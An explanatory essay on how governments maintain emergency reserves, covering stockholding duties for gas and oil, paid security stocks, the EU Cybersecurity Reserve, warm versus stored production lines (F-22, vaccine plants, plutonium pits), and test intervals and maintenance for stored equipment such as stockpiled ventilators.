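The Finnish gas duty expired at the end of 2025 because the ministry didn't have enough drafting staff to extend it in time. The government proposed an extension on 12 February 2026, and in March parliament approved one that runs to the end of 2027. The Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Huoltovarmuus* (2026) puts the possible extra cost to the supply agency at €6.2 million a year.

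Most of that cost arises because the extension lets a firm count its older compulsory stock towards the EU's 15 per cent and then use that stock over the winter. This saves the firm money, but the stock may no longer be there for its original purpose in Finland. To keep to its five-month target, the agency has to make up the difference from state stocks. It expects to pay about €1.5 million a year to reserve storage capacity and a further €4.7 million for replacement fuel. If firms couldn't count the older stocks towards the EU requirement, the agency wouldn't need to buy the replacement fuel, but the firms would have to store more gas.

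The agency doesn't expect to need money from the state budget for this. A fee on electricity and fuels finances its fund, so energy users in general pay for the 50 firms' relief.

### Paying firms to hold more

Finland gives companies more support for holding some other materials, in what it calls security stocks. The supply agency agrees with a company on an amount to hold beyond its normal business needs. The company buys and manages the goods, and the agency's fund pays an interest subsidy and storage aid. In February 2026 the government widened the programme to cover materials for several more uses, including aircraft de-icing, medicine production and printed newspapers.

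Suppose a manufacturer normally keeps €1 million of a raw material and agrees to keep another €1 million. If it borrows at 5 per cent and storage costs €30,000 a year, the extra stock costs it €80,000 a year. A subsidy only has to cover that €80,000, while a government buying the same stock would have to pay the full €1 million up front. But it is hard to know how much the company would have held without the subsidy. A firm already planning to keep €1.5 million has good reason to report its normal stock as €1 million.

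Switzerland's national system uses similar payments but makes participation compulsory for many companies. A company that imports or first sells certain goods, including fuels, staple foods and some medicines, must sign a stockholding contract with the federal supply office. For petrol, diesel and heating oil, the stocks are meant to cover about four and a half months of normal use. The company owns the goods and rotates them through its ordinary sales. It can pay for them with a bank loan that the federal government guarantees, which lowers the interest rate. If the company goes bankrupt, the government has a claim on the goods ahead of other creditors.

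Private industry bodies manage guarantee funds that cover the running costs. They collect a fee when goods are imported or first sold, and use it to compensate holders for storage costs and price losses. The Swiss system would therefore have protected the Finnish gas firm that lost €1.2 million much better. But a fund that repaid every loss in full would give holders little reason to time their purchases well, so the rules for calculating compensation are very important.

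Paying those who hold a reserve also makes it easier to defend politically. In 2019 the Swiss government proposed ending the compulsory coffee stocks, arguing that coffee isn't essential to life. Many of the companies that held them objected, and the government backed down. This suggests that payment can help a reserve survive quiet years, but also that paid holders may defend stocks the country doesn't need.

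### A central agency and its levy

EU law lets each country choose who holds its emergency oil stocks. Under the oil stocks directive, 2009/119/EC, a government can hold the oil itself, put the duty on companies, set up a single central stockholding entity (a non-profit body that buys and manages oil), or combine these. In every case, the government remains responsible if the total falls short. In July 2026 the EU's emergency stocks came to 103.5 million tonnes, 4.2 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks slightly down; commercial stocks up in July 2026* (2026).

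In Germany, refiners and importers must belong to a stockholding association called the EBV. It borrows money to buy oil, and its members pay a contribution on the fuel they bring to market. The contributions cover interest, storage and administration, and the oil is collateral for the loans. A fall in the oil price does no immediate damage, because the association rarely has to sell. It loses money only if it sells at the lower price, for instance because national demand has shrunk and it needs less oil.

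The levy can be small. Suppose an agency must hold 90 days of national sales, or about a quarter of a tonne for every tonne sold in a year. If a tonne costs €700, interest is 4 per cent and storing it costs €12 a year, holding one tonne costs €40 a year. The levy has to raise about €10 for each tonne sold, which for diesel is less than one cent a litre.

An agency can also store in bulk, which a small importer can't do cheaply. It makes evasion harder too, because governments can base a levy on the sales records they already keep for fuel tax, while inspectors enforcing a duty on firms have to check tanks at many sites. The drawback is that an agency is a permanent organisation with its own debts and tanks, and some interest in keeping them.

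### Tickets: claims on someone else's oil

A company or agency that is short of its required oil stock can buy a ticket instead of more oil. A ticket is a contract that reserves part of another holder's surplus. The seller promises to keep the oil available for a set period, often a few months, and can't count it towards its own obligation. The buyer counts it instead, and may buy the oil at the market price if there is a crisis. The oil can be in another EU country if both governments approve, and the host government must not stop it from leaving.

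Suppose a Belgian holder needs another 100,000 tonnes of diesel for three months. To buy it at €700 a tonne, the holder would have to raise €70 million, and interest at 4 per cent would come to €700,000 for the quarter, not counting storage costs. If a Dutch company with spare diesel charges €1.50 per tonne per month, the ticket costs €450,000. The Dutch company still owns and stores the diesel and bears any fall in its price.

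Tickets are useful for covering a temporary gap, such as when a tank is under repair, but less convincing as a permanent reserve. The buyer has secured a quantity but will pay the crisis price for it, so a ticket gives no protection against expensive oil. More importantly, the Dutch company may have been planning to hold that diesel anyway. In that case the ticket has only reclassified 100,000 tonnes in the statistics, and Europe has no more diesel than before. Tickets also expire, and if the market tightens before a crisis, companies will sell their surplus and offer fewer new tickets.

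### Hiring cyber responders in advance

A government that may suddenly need skilled people can employ them permanently or arrange in advance to hire them from firms. The EU does the latter for cyberattacks. Its *Cyber Solidarity Act* (Regulation (EU) 2025/38) creates a Cybersecurity Reserve of private companies that help national authorities and EU institutions respond to serious incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve and signs the contracts.

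An authority under attack must first take all appropriate measures of its own. It then sends ENISA a request that describes the incident and the help it needs. ENISA weighs the severity of the attack, the kind of organisation affected and the risk that the damage will spread to other countries. It must reply within 48 hours, but that deadline covers only the reply. The act sets no specific readiness time for the companies, requiring only that they be able to provide the service "within a short timeframe".

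The reserve can include services that a company has committed in advance. Services not needed for an incident during the agreed period become preparedness work, such as training or exercises. For example, if a contract reserves 100 expert days and an attack uses 30, the company owes 70 days of preparedness work, on conditions it had to set out in its bid. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* presents this as a way to use EU money effectively.

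Converting unused days to training is a clever answer to the complaint that idle capacity is wasted, but its weakness is timing. If a company with a calendar-year contract could start converting days in September, it might have few left for an attack in December. The act avoids this in principle by converting only the days still unused at the end of the commitment period. But the training then has to happen while the company is presumably also on call for the next period, so a buyer should check that it hasn't counted the same staff for both training and reserve.

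The act doesn't set a minimum either. It says the reserve "may" include services committed in advance, and it lets the European Commission specify how many services the reserve needs. The amount of help available therefore depends mostly on the budget and the contracts.

That budget is modest. The Commission gave ENISA €36 million over three years, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025). In one call for bids, ENISA offered three companies at most €18 million over four years to cover nine member states, an average of €500,000 per country per year. If an expert costs €1,000 a day, that buys each country 500 days of work a year, or slightly more than two people working full time. A large attack could use up those days in a few weeks.

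The reserve was due to start operating by late 2025, but BidsFactory's *Supporting ENISA for the provision of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve services Austria* (2026) shows that ENISA was still looking for companies to cover Austria in May 2026. Pisonero Hernández's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* reports that Moldova was then the only country outside the EU to have benefited, and that ENISA declined to reveal which services it had provided or to whom. The EU added Ukraine on 15 June, according to Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve*. ENISA has to report on the reserve's use at least twice a year to a group of national authorities, but outsiders can't yet tell how many of the days went to real incidents, or whether help arrived in time.

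### Which arrangement suits which reserve

State ownership makes most sense when private firms have no everyday use for the goods, or when the government needs to decide exactly who gets them. Ships for carrying an army overseas meet both conditions. State-owned reserves typically fail when the government sells them to fund other spending, as in the American oil sales described earlier. A law can require that money from sales go only towards refilling the reserve, but the legislature can repeal that law.

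For goods that established companies already buy and sell in large amounts, it is usually simpler to require firms to hold the reserve. They have the tanks and the customers, so rotation costs them little, and the treasury pays almost nothing. The main problem tends to be double counting. For example, a company might report the same diesel both as its own compulsory stock and as the oil behind a ticket it has sold. The EU directive tries to prevent this by requiring a register of where the emergency oil is and who owns it, and by letting each quantity count only once. Greece subtracts emergency stocks before counting commercial ones for the same reason. A government can also permit double counting deliberately, as Finland's gas rules do, but it should then work out who will replace the stock and at what cost.

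A central agency is a better choice where many small importers share a market and the goods keep well. Consumers will pay most of its levy through higher prices. I hesitate to call that a failure in itself, because the reserve protects fuel users, and firms with a storage duty also pass on their costs when they can.

 

A charge of less than a cent a litre attracts little attention, so the agency faces little pressure to keep its costs down or to shrink when demand falls. A flat charge on fuel also takes a larger share of income from poorer households that depend on a car or oil heating.

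Contracts work well for skills and production capacity, such as vaccine lines, that a government rarely needs and couldn't easily keep up to date itself. However, a supplier could sell the same capacity twice. ENISA's *Annual List of Contractors 2025* (2026) shows how this could happen. In 2025, mostly under the scheme that preceded the reserve, Airbus Protect had contracts to support Austria, France, Germany and Luxembourg, and Reversec had contracts to support Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Nothing in the list suggests that either company promised more than it could deliver, and a large firm may well have separate teams for each country.

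A company with 30 responders might promise ten to each of four countries. It could keep its word as long as no more than three called at once, and in most years nobody would notice the problem. But a single attack on widely used software could lead all four to call on the same morning. None of the selection criteria listed in the Cyber Solidarity Act limits how many countries may rely on the same team, although ENISA can add criteria. A buyer can protect itself by requiring each supplier to disclose every other promise that depends on the same staff, and by paying only for the number of people the supplier could send if all its customers called at once.

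## Whether to keep a production line warm, store it or rebuild it

A government that wants to be able to make vaccines or aircraft in an emergency can pay for a warm line, which keeps producing at a low rate in the meantime. It can instead have a stored line, where production stops but the owner preserves the tools. Or it can keep nothing and build a new line when the need arises.

Keeping a production line warm costs the most each year. Storing it or rebuilding it later is cheaper until an emergency, when the country has to wait longer for output, pay to restart or build the line, and put up with slow work and mistakes from people who are out of practice.

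### A worked example

Suppose each month without an emergency product costs a country $100 million. The numbers in the table are illustrative, with money in millions of dollars.

| | Warm line | Stored line | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep per year | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Readiness time | 1 month | 10 months | 30 months |
| Loss while waiting | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Restarting or building | 10 | 150 | 600 |
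| Slow work and mistakes | 0 | 60 | 110 |
| Total per emergency | 110 | 1,210 | 3,710 |

If the yearly chance of an emergency is p, the expected yearly cost in millions of dollars is 60 + 110p for the warm line, 5 + 1,210p for the stored line and 3,710p for rebuilding. The warm line costs $55 million a year more than the stored one but saves $1,100 million in an emergency, so it is cheaper when p is above 55/1,100, or 5 per cent. The stored line is cheaper than rebuilding when p is above 5/2,500, or 0.2 per cent.

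Most of the warm line's advantage comes from the nine months it saves. If each month of delay cost $300 million, the warm line would break even at a yearly emergency probability of 1.9 per cent. If the government already had enough stock to cover those nine months, the break-even probability would rise to 27.5 per cent. A stock and a stored line together may therefore be better value than a warm line, provided the product keeps and someone knows in advance what the emergency will require. This works for a standard antibiotic but not for a vaccine against an unknown virus.

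Sales to ordinary customers also lower the break-even substantially. If they cut the warm line's net upkeep from $60 million to $30 million, the break-even falls to 2.3 per cent.

The table uses the same restart cost for a line stored for 20 years as for a line stored for one, and that cost is probably the least realistic number in the example.

### How quickly organisations forget

Workers usually make a complicated product faster as they make more of it. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the labour needed for each unit falls by a fixed percentage every time total past output doubles. The usual form of the curve assumes that experience never fades.

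In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated how quickly production experience is lost, using data from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. In their model, a yard's experience each month equals its new output plus a fraction of the previous month's experience. A fraction of 1 would mean that no experience is lost. The fraction that best explained each yard's output, given its labour and building berths, was about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would have 0.75^12, or about 3 per cent, of its experience left after a year. This one-year figure is an extrapolation, because the yards were busy throughout the war.

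In 2000 the economist Lanier Benkard found much slower forgetting at Lockheed, using its records of the labour that went into each L-1011, a wide-body airliner. The programme is a good test of forgetting because output rose in the early 1970s, fell sharply and then recovered. Labour per aircraft rose after output dropped, whereas an ordinary learning curve would have it falling throughout. Some of the increase came from a new version of the aircraft, so Benkard let experience on one version carry over only partly to the other. He estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 per cent of its experience a month, or 39 per cent a year.

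Suppose labour per unit falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. After a year without production, a restarted line would need about 17 per cent more labour per unit at Benkard's rate, and three times as much as before the stoppage at the shipyard rate.

Later work on the shipyards supports something closer to the lower figure. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used new data from the National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier research had reported. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had already found that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose alongside equipment per worker and the ships' risk of developing dangerous fractures. If part of the improvement came from more equipment and lower quality, the yards had less know-how to lose.

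A few per cent a month is therefore a more sensible planning assumption than 25 per cent. But the lower figure comes from factories that stayed open, and the owner of a stored line usually lays off nearly everyone at once, so much of the loss could happen at the start. An earlier RAND study is consistent with this, though its sample of 11 aircraft, helicopter and missile programmes is too small to settle the question. It found no correlation between the length of a production gap and unit costs after the restart.

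### The F-22: cheap tools and expensive suppliers

Production of the F-22, an American fighter aircraft, ended at 187 aircraft. Before the line closed, the Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation, to compare ways of keeping the ability to build more. *Ending F-22A Production* (2010) estimates the cost of another 75 aircraft under three of these options: continuing production at 20 a year, keeping the line warm by making five a year for three years before speeding up again, and storing the line, with a two-year gap in funding.

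| | Closing, storing and restarting | Cost to build each aircraft | Total programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued production | $79 million | $139 million | $13 billion |
| Warm line | $111 million | $154 million | $16 billion |
| Stored line | $513 million | $179 million | $17 billion |

Stopping and restarting F-22A production would have cost $4 billion more than continuing it. Closing, storing and reopening the line accounts for only $434 million of that, and about $3 billion comes from the higher cost of building each aircraft. Part of that increase comes from a slow first two years, but RAND's 2011 follow-up, *Retaining F-22A Tooling*, identifies lost learning as the largest component.

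The warm line looks only slightly cheaper than the stored one, even though RAND assumed the Air Force would definitely buy all 75 aircraft. A government that only might need them would have to pay for the warm line whether or not it turned out to need them, though it would get 15 fighters for its money. It would pay most of the stored line's costs only if it restarted production.

RAND was sceptical of leaving the tools under covers on the factory floor, which it said "provides the appearance of maintaining a production capability" without preserving the knowledge or the workforce. It suggested keeping a small group of experienced people on the programme. Employing a hundred full-time staff for two years would cost about $65 million, part of a likely restart bill of $330 million.

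Suppliers were a bigger worry. The main contractors thought that about a fifth of their subcontractors had an even chance of problems that might make them unavailable after a two-year gap. Some would have to requalify, which meant proving again that their parts met the specification. RAND estimated that this would most likely cost $129 million, with a range of $40 million to $281 million. For some parts, requalifying the supplier could cost more than buying enough for all 75 aircraft before the line closed. Buying a stock of those parts was thus the cheapest way to preserve that capacity, but the programme office would have needed special permission from Congress.

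Keeping the tools was cheap by comparison. The programme had about 39,700 government-owned tools, including 9,800 that were useful only for production. The 2011 study estimated that keeping those 9,800 would add $17 million for packing and moving, then $150,000 a year, because they could be stored outdoors in metal shipping containers. The total over 20 years would be $20 million. The tools had originally cost $194 million. If replacements cost the same, keeping the old ones would pay off with at least a one in ten chance of needing them during that time. RAND also noted that they might help with major repairs.

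An Air Force spokeswoman said the service was storing tools only to support the existing fleet, not to keep the option of restarting production (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2011).

The estimated cost of a restart then rose sharply. In 2011 RAND expected preparations for a restart between 2013 and 2016 to cost $307 million. A later Air Force study, which The War Zone's *Here's the F-22 Production Restart Study the USAF Has Kept Secret* made public, lists items that add up to almost $9.9 billion. The largest is $5.8 billion to redesign four subsystems, including the radar and the engine, neither of which was still in production. The estimate for requalifying suppliers of parts and materials rose from about $134 million to $1.2 billion. Refurbishing the tools would cost $228 million, about 2 per cent of the total.

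The two estimates cover different work and use different years' prices, so the thirtyfold increase overstates the decay. Still, storing the government's tools did not keep an engine factory open or a radar component on the market. Anyone relying on a stored line should probably redo the restart estimate every few years and include the suppliers in it.

### Fogbank: a process nobody had written down

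When the United States refurbished the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on submarines, it had to recover the process for making a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The GAO reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, no longer knew how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

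In 2000 the NNSA identified Fogbank as one of the main technical risks of the refurbishment and drew up a plan to reduce the risk. The auditors found that it failed to carry out the plan effectively. It eventually made the material again, but the problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008.

Good records would have helped, and they are cheap. When the F-22 line closed, the Air Force planned to pay its contractors for "smartbooks", detailed accounts of how workers made and assembled the aircraft. But people can only write down the steps they know to be important. It is better to test the records by having a new team make a small batch from them while the experienced workers are still around to correct mistakes. This testing happens all the time on a warm line, but the owner of a stored line has to schedule and pay for it.

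### The American vaccine centres

In 2012 the US Department of Health and Human Services chose Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Novartis in North Carolina and the Texas A&M University System to run Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. The department initially put in about $400 million, and the partners also contributed. The plants were meant to help develop vaccines and drugs in normal times and switch to mass production in a pandemic. Emergent's target was 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of receiving the virus strain, with the first doses ready in 12 weeks.

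The plan depended on the plants having enough to do between emergencies. The North Carolina plant, which the flu vaccine company Seqirus later took over, makes seasonal flu vaccine for ordinary customers every year, so its staff practise on nearly the same product they would make in a flu pandemic. Emergent's Baltimore plant had no comparable business. Before Covid-19 it had mostly worked on small amounts of experimental products, and the government had placed few orders there.

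In June 2020 the government gave Emergent a $628 million order. Most of the money went to reserving space at the Baltimore plant through 2021, at about $27 million a month. Also that June, a federal review warned that the plant needed more trained staff and better quality control. Emergent hired quickly and began making the active ingredient for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

The public learned in March 2021 that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a Johnson & Johnson batch, spoiling up to 15 million doses. Food and Drug Administration inspectors visited in April and found that Emergent had not trained workers adequately to prevent such contamination and had not investigated it thoroughly. The government moved AstraZeneca's production elsewhere, and the plant stopped making new material until the summer. Emergent and the government ended the contract that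 November. A House of Representatives inquiry concluded in 2022 that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had gone to waste.

Lack of practice doesn't fully explain the mistake. Making two similar vaccines in one building was risky, and an experienced company could have made the same mistake under that pressure. But the government had bought a building, and for eight years neither the government nor the market supplied enough work to keep a large staff in practice. An availability payment could not give Emergent a workforce that had already made large batches together, so new employees had to learn during the emergency, on products the country urgently needed.

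### Europe's "ever-warm" contracts

The EU took a different approach after the pandemic. In June 2023 the European Commission signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, including Pfizer and the Spanish company Hipra, under a scheme called EU FAB. The EU pays them up to about €160 million a year to reserve what the Commission calls "ever-warm" capacity for up to 325 million doses a year. In a health emergency the EU can activate the contracts and get priority.

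The fee comes to about 49 cents a year for each dose of yearly capacity. As with a legal minimum, we can work backwards from the fee to the losses it would have to prevent. If the yearly chance of a pandemic that needs the capacity is 2 per cent, the reservation must prevent at least €8 billion of losses in that pandemic to be worth the full fee. The EU economy produces several times that much every day, so getting doses even slightly sooner could justify the fee.

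The contracts deal with the staffing problem mainly by using companies that already make vaccines, so many of the people and quality systems the EU would need are at work on commercial products. The fee pays these companies to keep the reserved facilities up to date, monitor their supply chains and stockpile inputs where necessary. The contracts also cover several vaccine technologies, including the mRNA method behind Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, so the EU has some protection if one of them doesn't suit the next virus.

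Making commercial products only partly prepares a team for emergency production. A team that makes one vaccine every day may still need months to learn another company's process. Its ordinary products will also have customers during a pandemic, and the EU should know which customers would have to wait. The capacity of 325 million doses a year is roughly 27 million a month once everything is running, but it doesn't show how long the first month's output would take to arrive, which matters most in the worked example. The American contract with Emergent did set a readiness time, but the plant's later performance shows that somebody also has to test whether the plant can meet it.

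EU FAB began too late to be tested in the Covid-19 pandemic. A careful buyer would have the manufacturers make trial batches in the reserved facilities, with the staff they plan to use in an emergency, and pay the full fee only if the batches passed inspection.

### A law that requires output: plutonium pits

Most legal minimums apply to stocks or installed capacity, but a United States law, 50 U.S.C. 2538a, requires a rate of production for pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons.

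The country had lost this capability twice. Its pit factory at Rocky Flats, in Colorado, stopped production in 1989 after a federal raid over environmental crimes. Los Alamos National Laboratory then made about 30 pits between 2007 and 2011 before it stopped too. In 2014 Congress put a schedule into law. It required the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, to produce at least 10 pits for the stockpile in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. For 2027 it called for a demonstration of at least 90 days at a rate equivalent to 80 pits a year. In 2019 Congress replaced the demonstration with a requirement to produce at least 80 pits in 2030.

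The original demonstration was an interesting design for idle capacity because it would have shown that the people and equipment could work at the required speed, without obliging the government to buy 80 pits every year. A similar rule might require a vaccine plant to run at full rate for one month every two years.

The NNSA has not kept to the schedule. Los Alamos completed its first pit for the stockpile in October 2024, and there is no public evidence that it made nine more that year. The agency did not expect to reach 30 a year there until about 2028. In 2021 it acknowledged that it would miss the 2030 requirement because a second factory, in South Carolina, would not be ready in time. In 2023 the GAO found that the NNSA had no complete schedule or cost estimate for the whole effort, and put the likely cost at $18 billion to $24 billion or more.

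The law has no real penalty for falling short. Each year the secretary of energy must certify that the department's plans and budget will meet the requirement. If the secretary can't, a council of senior defence and energy officials must send Congress a plan for catching up. This usefully forces the government to admit a shortfall, and the legal deadlines probably helped the programme's supporters argue for money. But a production shortfall takes longer to fix than an oil shortage, which a country can make up within months if the market allows. Congress set its first production deadline ten years ahead, and that was still too soon for a line that needed new staff and buildings.

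## How to keep stored goods and equipment working

Medicines expire in storage, rubber seals harden and batteries run flat. People who use a machine every day find such faults quickly, but nobody does in a locked warehouse, and the inventory still shows as many units as arrived. *Nuclear plant reliability analysis*, a study of safety systems that stand idle until an accident, distinguishes failures that are noticed when they happen from those that stay hidden until the next test. Most failures in a stored reserve are likely to be of the hidden kind.

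Stored equipment can also become unusable without deteriorating. A servicing contract may run out, or the only maker of a spare part may close, leaving nobody able to certify or repair the machine.

### How often to test

Tests find hidden failures, but a unit usually can't respond to an emergency while engineers are testing it. In *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981) worked out the test intervals that best balance finding failures against keeping equipment available, for standby equipment in American nuclear plants.

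Let λ be the failure rate, T the time between tests and τ the time each test takes the unit out of service. Just after a successful test, the chance that the unit has failed is zero. The chance then climbs steadily to about λT just before the next test, so on average it is λT/2. Testing also removes the unit for a time τ in every interval T, which adds τ/T. The unit is therefore unavailable for a share of the time equal to about

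λT/2 + τ/T.

A longer interval increases the first term and reduces the second. The slope of the sum is λ/2 − τ/T², and the sum is lowest where the slope is zero, at

T = √(2τ/λ).

Suppose a standby generator fails on average once every five years, or 1,825 days, and each test takes one day. The best interval between tests is √(2 × 1,825), or about 60 days, which leaves the generator unavailable about 3.3 per cent of the time. Half of that comes from hidden failures and half from the tests.

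| Time between tests | Share of time the generator is unavailable |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 14% |
| 30 days | 4% |
| 60 days | 3.3% |
| 120 days | 4% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 3 years | 25% |

The simple formula would give 30 per cent for the last figure, which is too high because it counts repeat failures, and a generator that has already failed can't fail again. The chance that a generator has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which averages 25 per cent over the three years and reaches 45 per cent on the last day.

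Testing twice or half as often as is ideal lowers availability by less than one percentage point, so a designer needs only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Lofgren and colleagues consider a case where the rate might be three times higher or lower than the best guess. The ideal interval then ranges from about five weeks to four months, and they conclude that the plant should test every month or two rather than, say, once a year. A reserve manager can estimate the rate well enough from past tests. If 18 of 100 units fail a yearly test, the rate is about one failure per unit every five years.

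The formula leaves out the cost of tests. Testing every 120 days instead of every 60 makes the generator unavailable for an extra 0.8 per cent of the time, which a planner can make up for by owning about 0.9 per cent more generators. If a generator costs $100,000 a year to hold, the extra capacity costs about $900 a year for each existing generator, and the longer interval saves three tests. Testing less often is therefore cheaper if a test costs more than about $300. Extra generators can make up for less testing in this way only if the units fail independently.

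### Faults that tests cause

Testers can break a part, cause a defect that shows up later, reconnect something wrongly or test the wrong component, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Lofgren and colleagues assume instead that a test does no damage.

If each test has the same chance of leaving a hidden fault, the best interval between tests doesn't change, but the unit is less reliable at every interval. If 2 per cent of tests leave a fault that nobody finds until the next test, the generator in the example is unavailable about 5.3 per cent of the time instead of 3.3, and only more careful testing can remove the difference.

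Testing also wears equipment out. An engine that can be started 200 times will last 33 years if tested every 60 days, but less than four if tested every week.

Equipment with alarms needs less frequent testing. McWilliams and Martz, in *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, account for both human error and a device that reports some failures as they happen. If a sensor caught half of the generator's failures immediately, the best test interval in the simple formula would rise from 60 days to 85. Cheap sensors for temperature, humidity and battery charge are therefore often worth buying for a warehouse that people seldom visit.

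Some failures don't depend on the test interval. A badly designed valve may stick one time in 50, whether it has waited a week or a year, so testing it more often won't help. *Risk Based Test Interval and Maintenance Optimisation*, a Swedish study, therefore recommends looking closely at the failure data before relying on this kind of calculation.

### Rotation through ordinary trade

Rotation usually works better than testing for goods that expire on a known date. A wholesaler that must hold six months' supply of an antibiotic ships the oldest boxes first and replaces them with new ones. Each box waits about six months longer than it otherwise would, and nobody throws any away.

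Rotation works only for reserves up to a certain size. Suppose the antibiotic keeps for three years and hospitals want at least one year of shelf life left when they receive it. Each box can then stay in the reserve for at most two years, so ordinary sales can refresh a stock of up to two years' normal use. If the government wants five years' use in store, the holder must replace two and a half years' worth every year. Hospitals will take only one year's worth, and the other one and a half years' worth will be wasted.

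Rotation does not work for goods that nobody uses in peacetime. For example, no hospital will buy smallpox vaccine from a stockpile a year before it expires. The American government's Strategic National Stockpile, a store of medicines and medical equipment for emergencies, holds many such goods. According to HSToday's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) committed nearly $5 billion to buying these supplies, mostly for anthrax and smallpox, between 2015 and 2021, not counting its Covid-19 money.

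The stockpile must therefore keep rebuying the same goods. If they all last five years, a budget of $500 million a year can keep at most $2.5 billion worth unexpired, with nothing left for storage or new products. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) describes this problem in practice. Another part of HHS makes the first purchase of many new drugs and vaccines, which the stockpile must then store and replace when they expire. The stockpile's budget had stayed fairly flat since 2002 while its duties grew. For 2019, officials requested enough extra money to replace expiring stock but not enough to fill all the gaps they had identified.

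With so little money, the stockpile's managers gave priority to products that the commercial market didn't supply. Each purchase was sensible, since a manager can usually order masks but can't order an anthrax treatment that no company makes. But the stockpile ended up holding mostly goods that managers couldn't rotate, and it was short of masks when Covid-19 made every hospital order them at once. Hospitals use masks every day, so managers could have rotated a larger reserve of them through ordinary trade.

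If stock can't be rotated, the holder can test old batches and extend the expiry dates of those that are still good. It can also store a longer-lasting ingredient or pay for production capacity instead, though that means a longer wait. Otherwise, the law that sets the minimum should also provide for replacement, because the first purchase covers only one shelf life.

### The American ventilators

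In the spring of 2020, American hospitals were short of ventilators. President Trump said the federal government had 10,000 in reserve. On 1 April, The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that another 2,109 in the stockpile were unavailable after a maintenance contract lapsed. By those figures, about one in six federal ventilators was out of use.

Vyaire Medical, which makes one of the models in the stockpile, had maintained some of the machines under a contract that ran out in late August 2019. HHS awarded a broader contract to Agiliti, a Minneapolis company that services medical equipment. Vyaire protested, and Agiliti was told to stop work before it had started. The dispute lasted until January. Agiliti's contract, which ProPublica lists as worth up to $42.5 million, took effect on 24 January 2020, three days after the United States confirmed its first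 Covid-19 case.

Maintenance had stopped for about five months. Agiliti's chief executive told the newspaper he didn't know "if anybody was responsible for those devices" during the gap. According to Agiliti, the government extended the contract on 1 April to speed up the work. HHS hoped to have the remaining machines ready by the end of the month.

Some of the ventilators that did reach hospitals had flat batteries or no oxygen hoses. California said 170 of its machines arrived broken. Federal officials disputed this and said the problems were limited to external batteries. New York also reported receiving machines that didn't work, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

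The lapse in maintenance probably doesn't explain all the faults. The New York Times noted that nobody knew whether some predated it. At the generator's rate of one failure in five years, only about 8 per cent of machines would fail in five months. The 2,109 weren't necessarily broken either. A Vyaire executive, whose company was taking calls from hospitals across the country, said that the machines reaching those hospitals didn't seem fundamentally broken but had probably gone without maintenance. An unserviced ventilator may work, but a doctor can't safely connect a patient to it until someone has checked it, so the lapse could put working machines out of use too.

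ASPR, the HHS preparedness office that runs the stockpile, states in *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance* that a contractor now services every stockpiled ventilator once a year, although the manufacturer recommends every two years. We can judge this interval by using the test formula to find the failure rate it suits. If a service takes a ventilator out of use for a week, yearly servicing is best for a machine that fails about once in 26 years. For one that fails every five years, the best interval would be about 160 days. But servicing costs money, which is a reason to do it less often.

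A yearly rule wouldn't have prevented the lapse in 2019, because there was no contractor to carry it out. The government could have avoided the gap by arranging a temporary contract with a third company in advance. Keeping the old contractor working until the new one started would also have filled the gap, but that contractor was the company protesting, so paying it during the dispute would have rewarded it for prolonging the argument. Such disputes are common enough to plan for. Vyaire protested again over a later HHS tender to store and maintain ventilators, and the GAO rejected that protest in *Vyaire Medical, Inc* (2023).

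The maintenance task also became much larger. In the spring of 2020, HHS signed ten contracts worth nearly $2.9 billion for about 198,000 more ventilators, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*. If the stockpile kept them all and each annual service cost $500, maintenance would cost about $99 million a year. Lawmakers should ask for the yearly maintenance cost before they approve buying emergency equipment in a crisis.

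### The oil reserve as a machine

The American oil reserve stores its crude in 60 underground salt caverns at four sites. Operators get the oil out by pumping water into the bottom of a cavern, which pushes the oil up through a well and into a pipeline. They refill the cavern by pumping oil in and disposing of the salt water that comes out. If a pump, pipe or well fails, they may be unable to get the oil out even though it is still usable.

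The Department of Energy's rules require the reserve to be able to release 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days. In its May 2026 audit, GAO found that nobody had tried anything close to this. The largest release before 2026, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, ran at about 1 million barrels a day, or just over 20 per cent of the required rate. It met the president's order without a major equipment failure or oil spill, but staff repeatedly had to make emergency repairs to leaking pumps and pipes.

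The 2022 release is good evidence that the reserve can deliver 1 million barrels a day for six months. It is much weaker evidence that the reserve can deliver 4.4 million a day, because higher flows strain the equipment more and require more of it to work at once. The department formally reviewed a 5-million-barrel test sale in 2014, but as of May 2026 it hadn't formally reviewed the 2022 sale of 180 million barrels.

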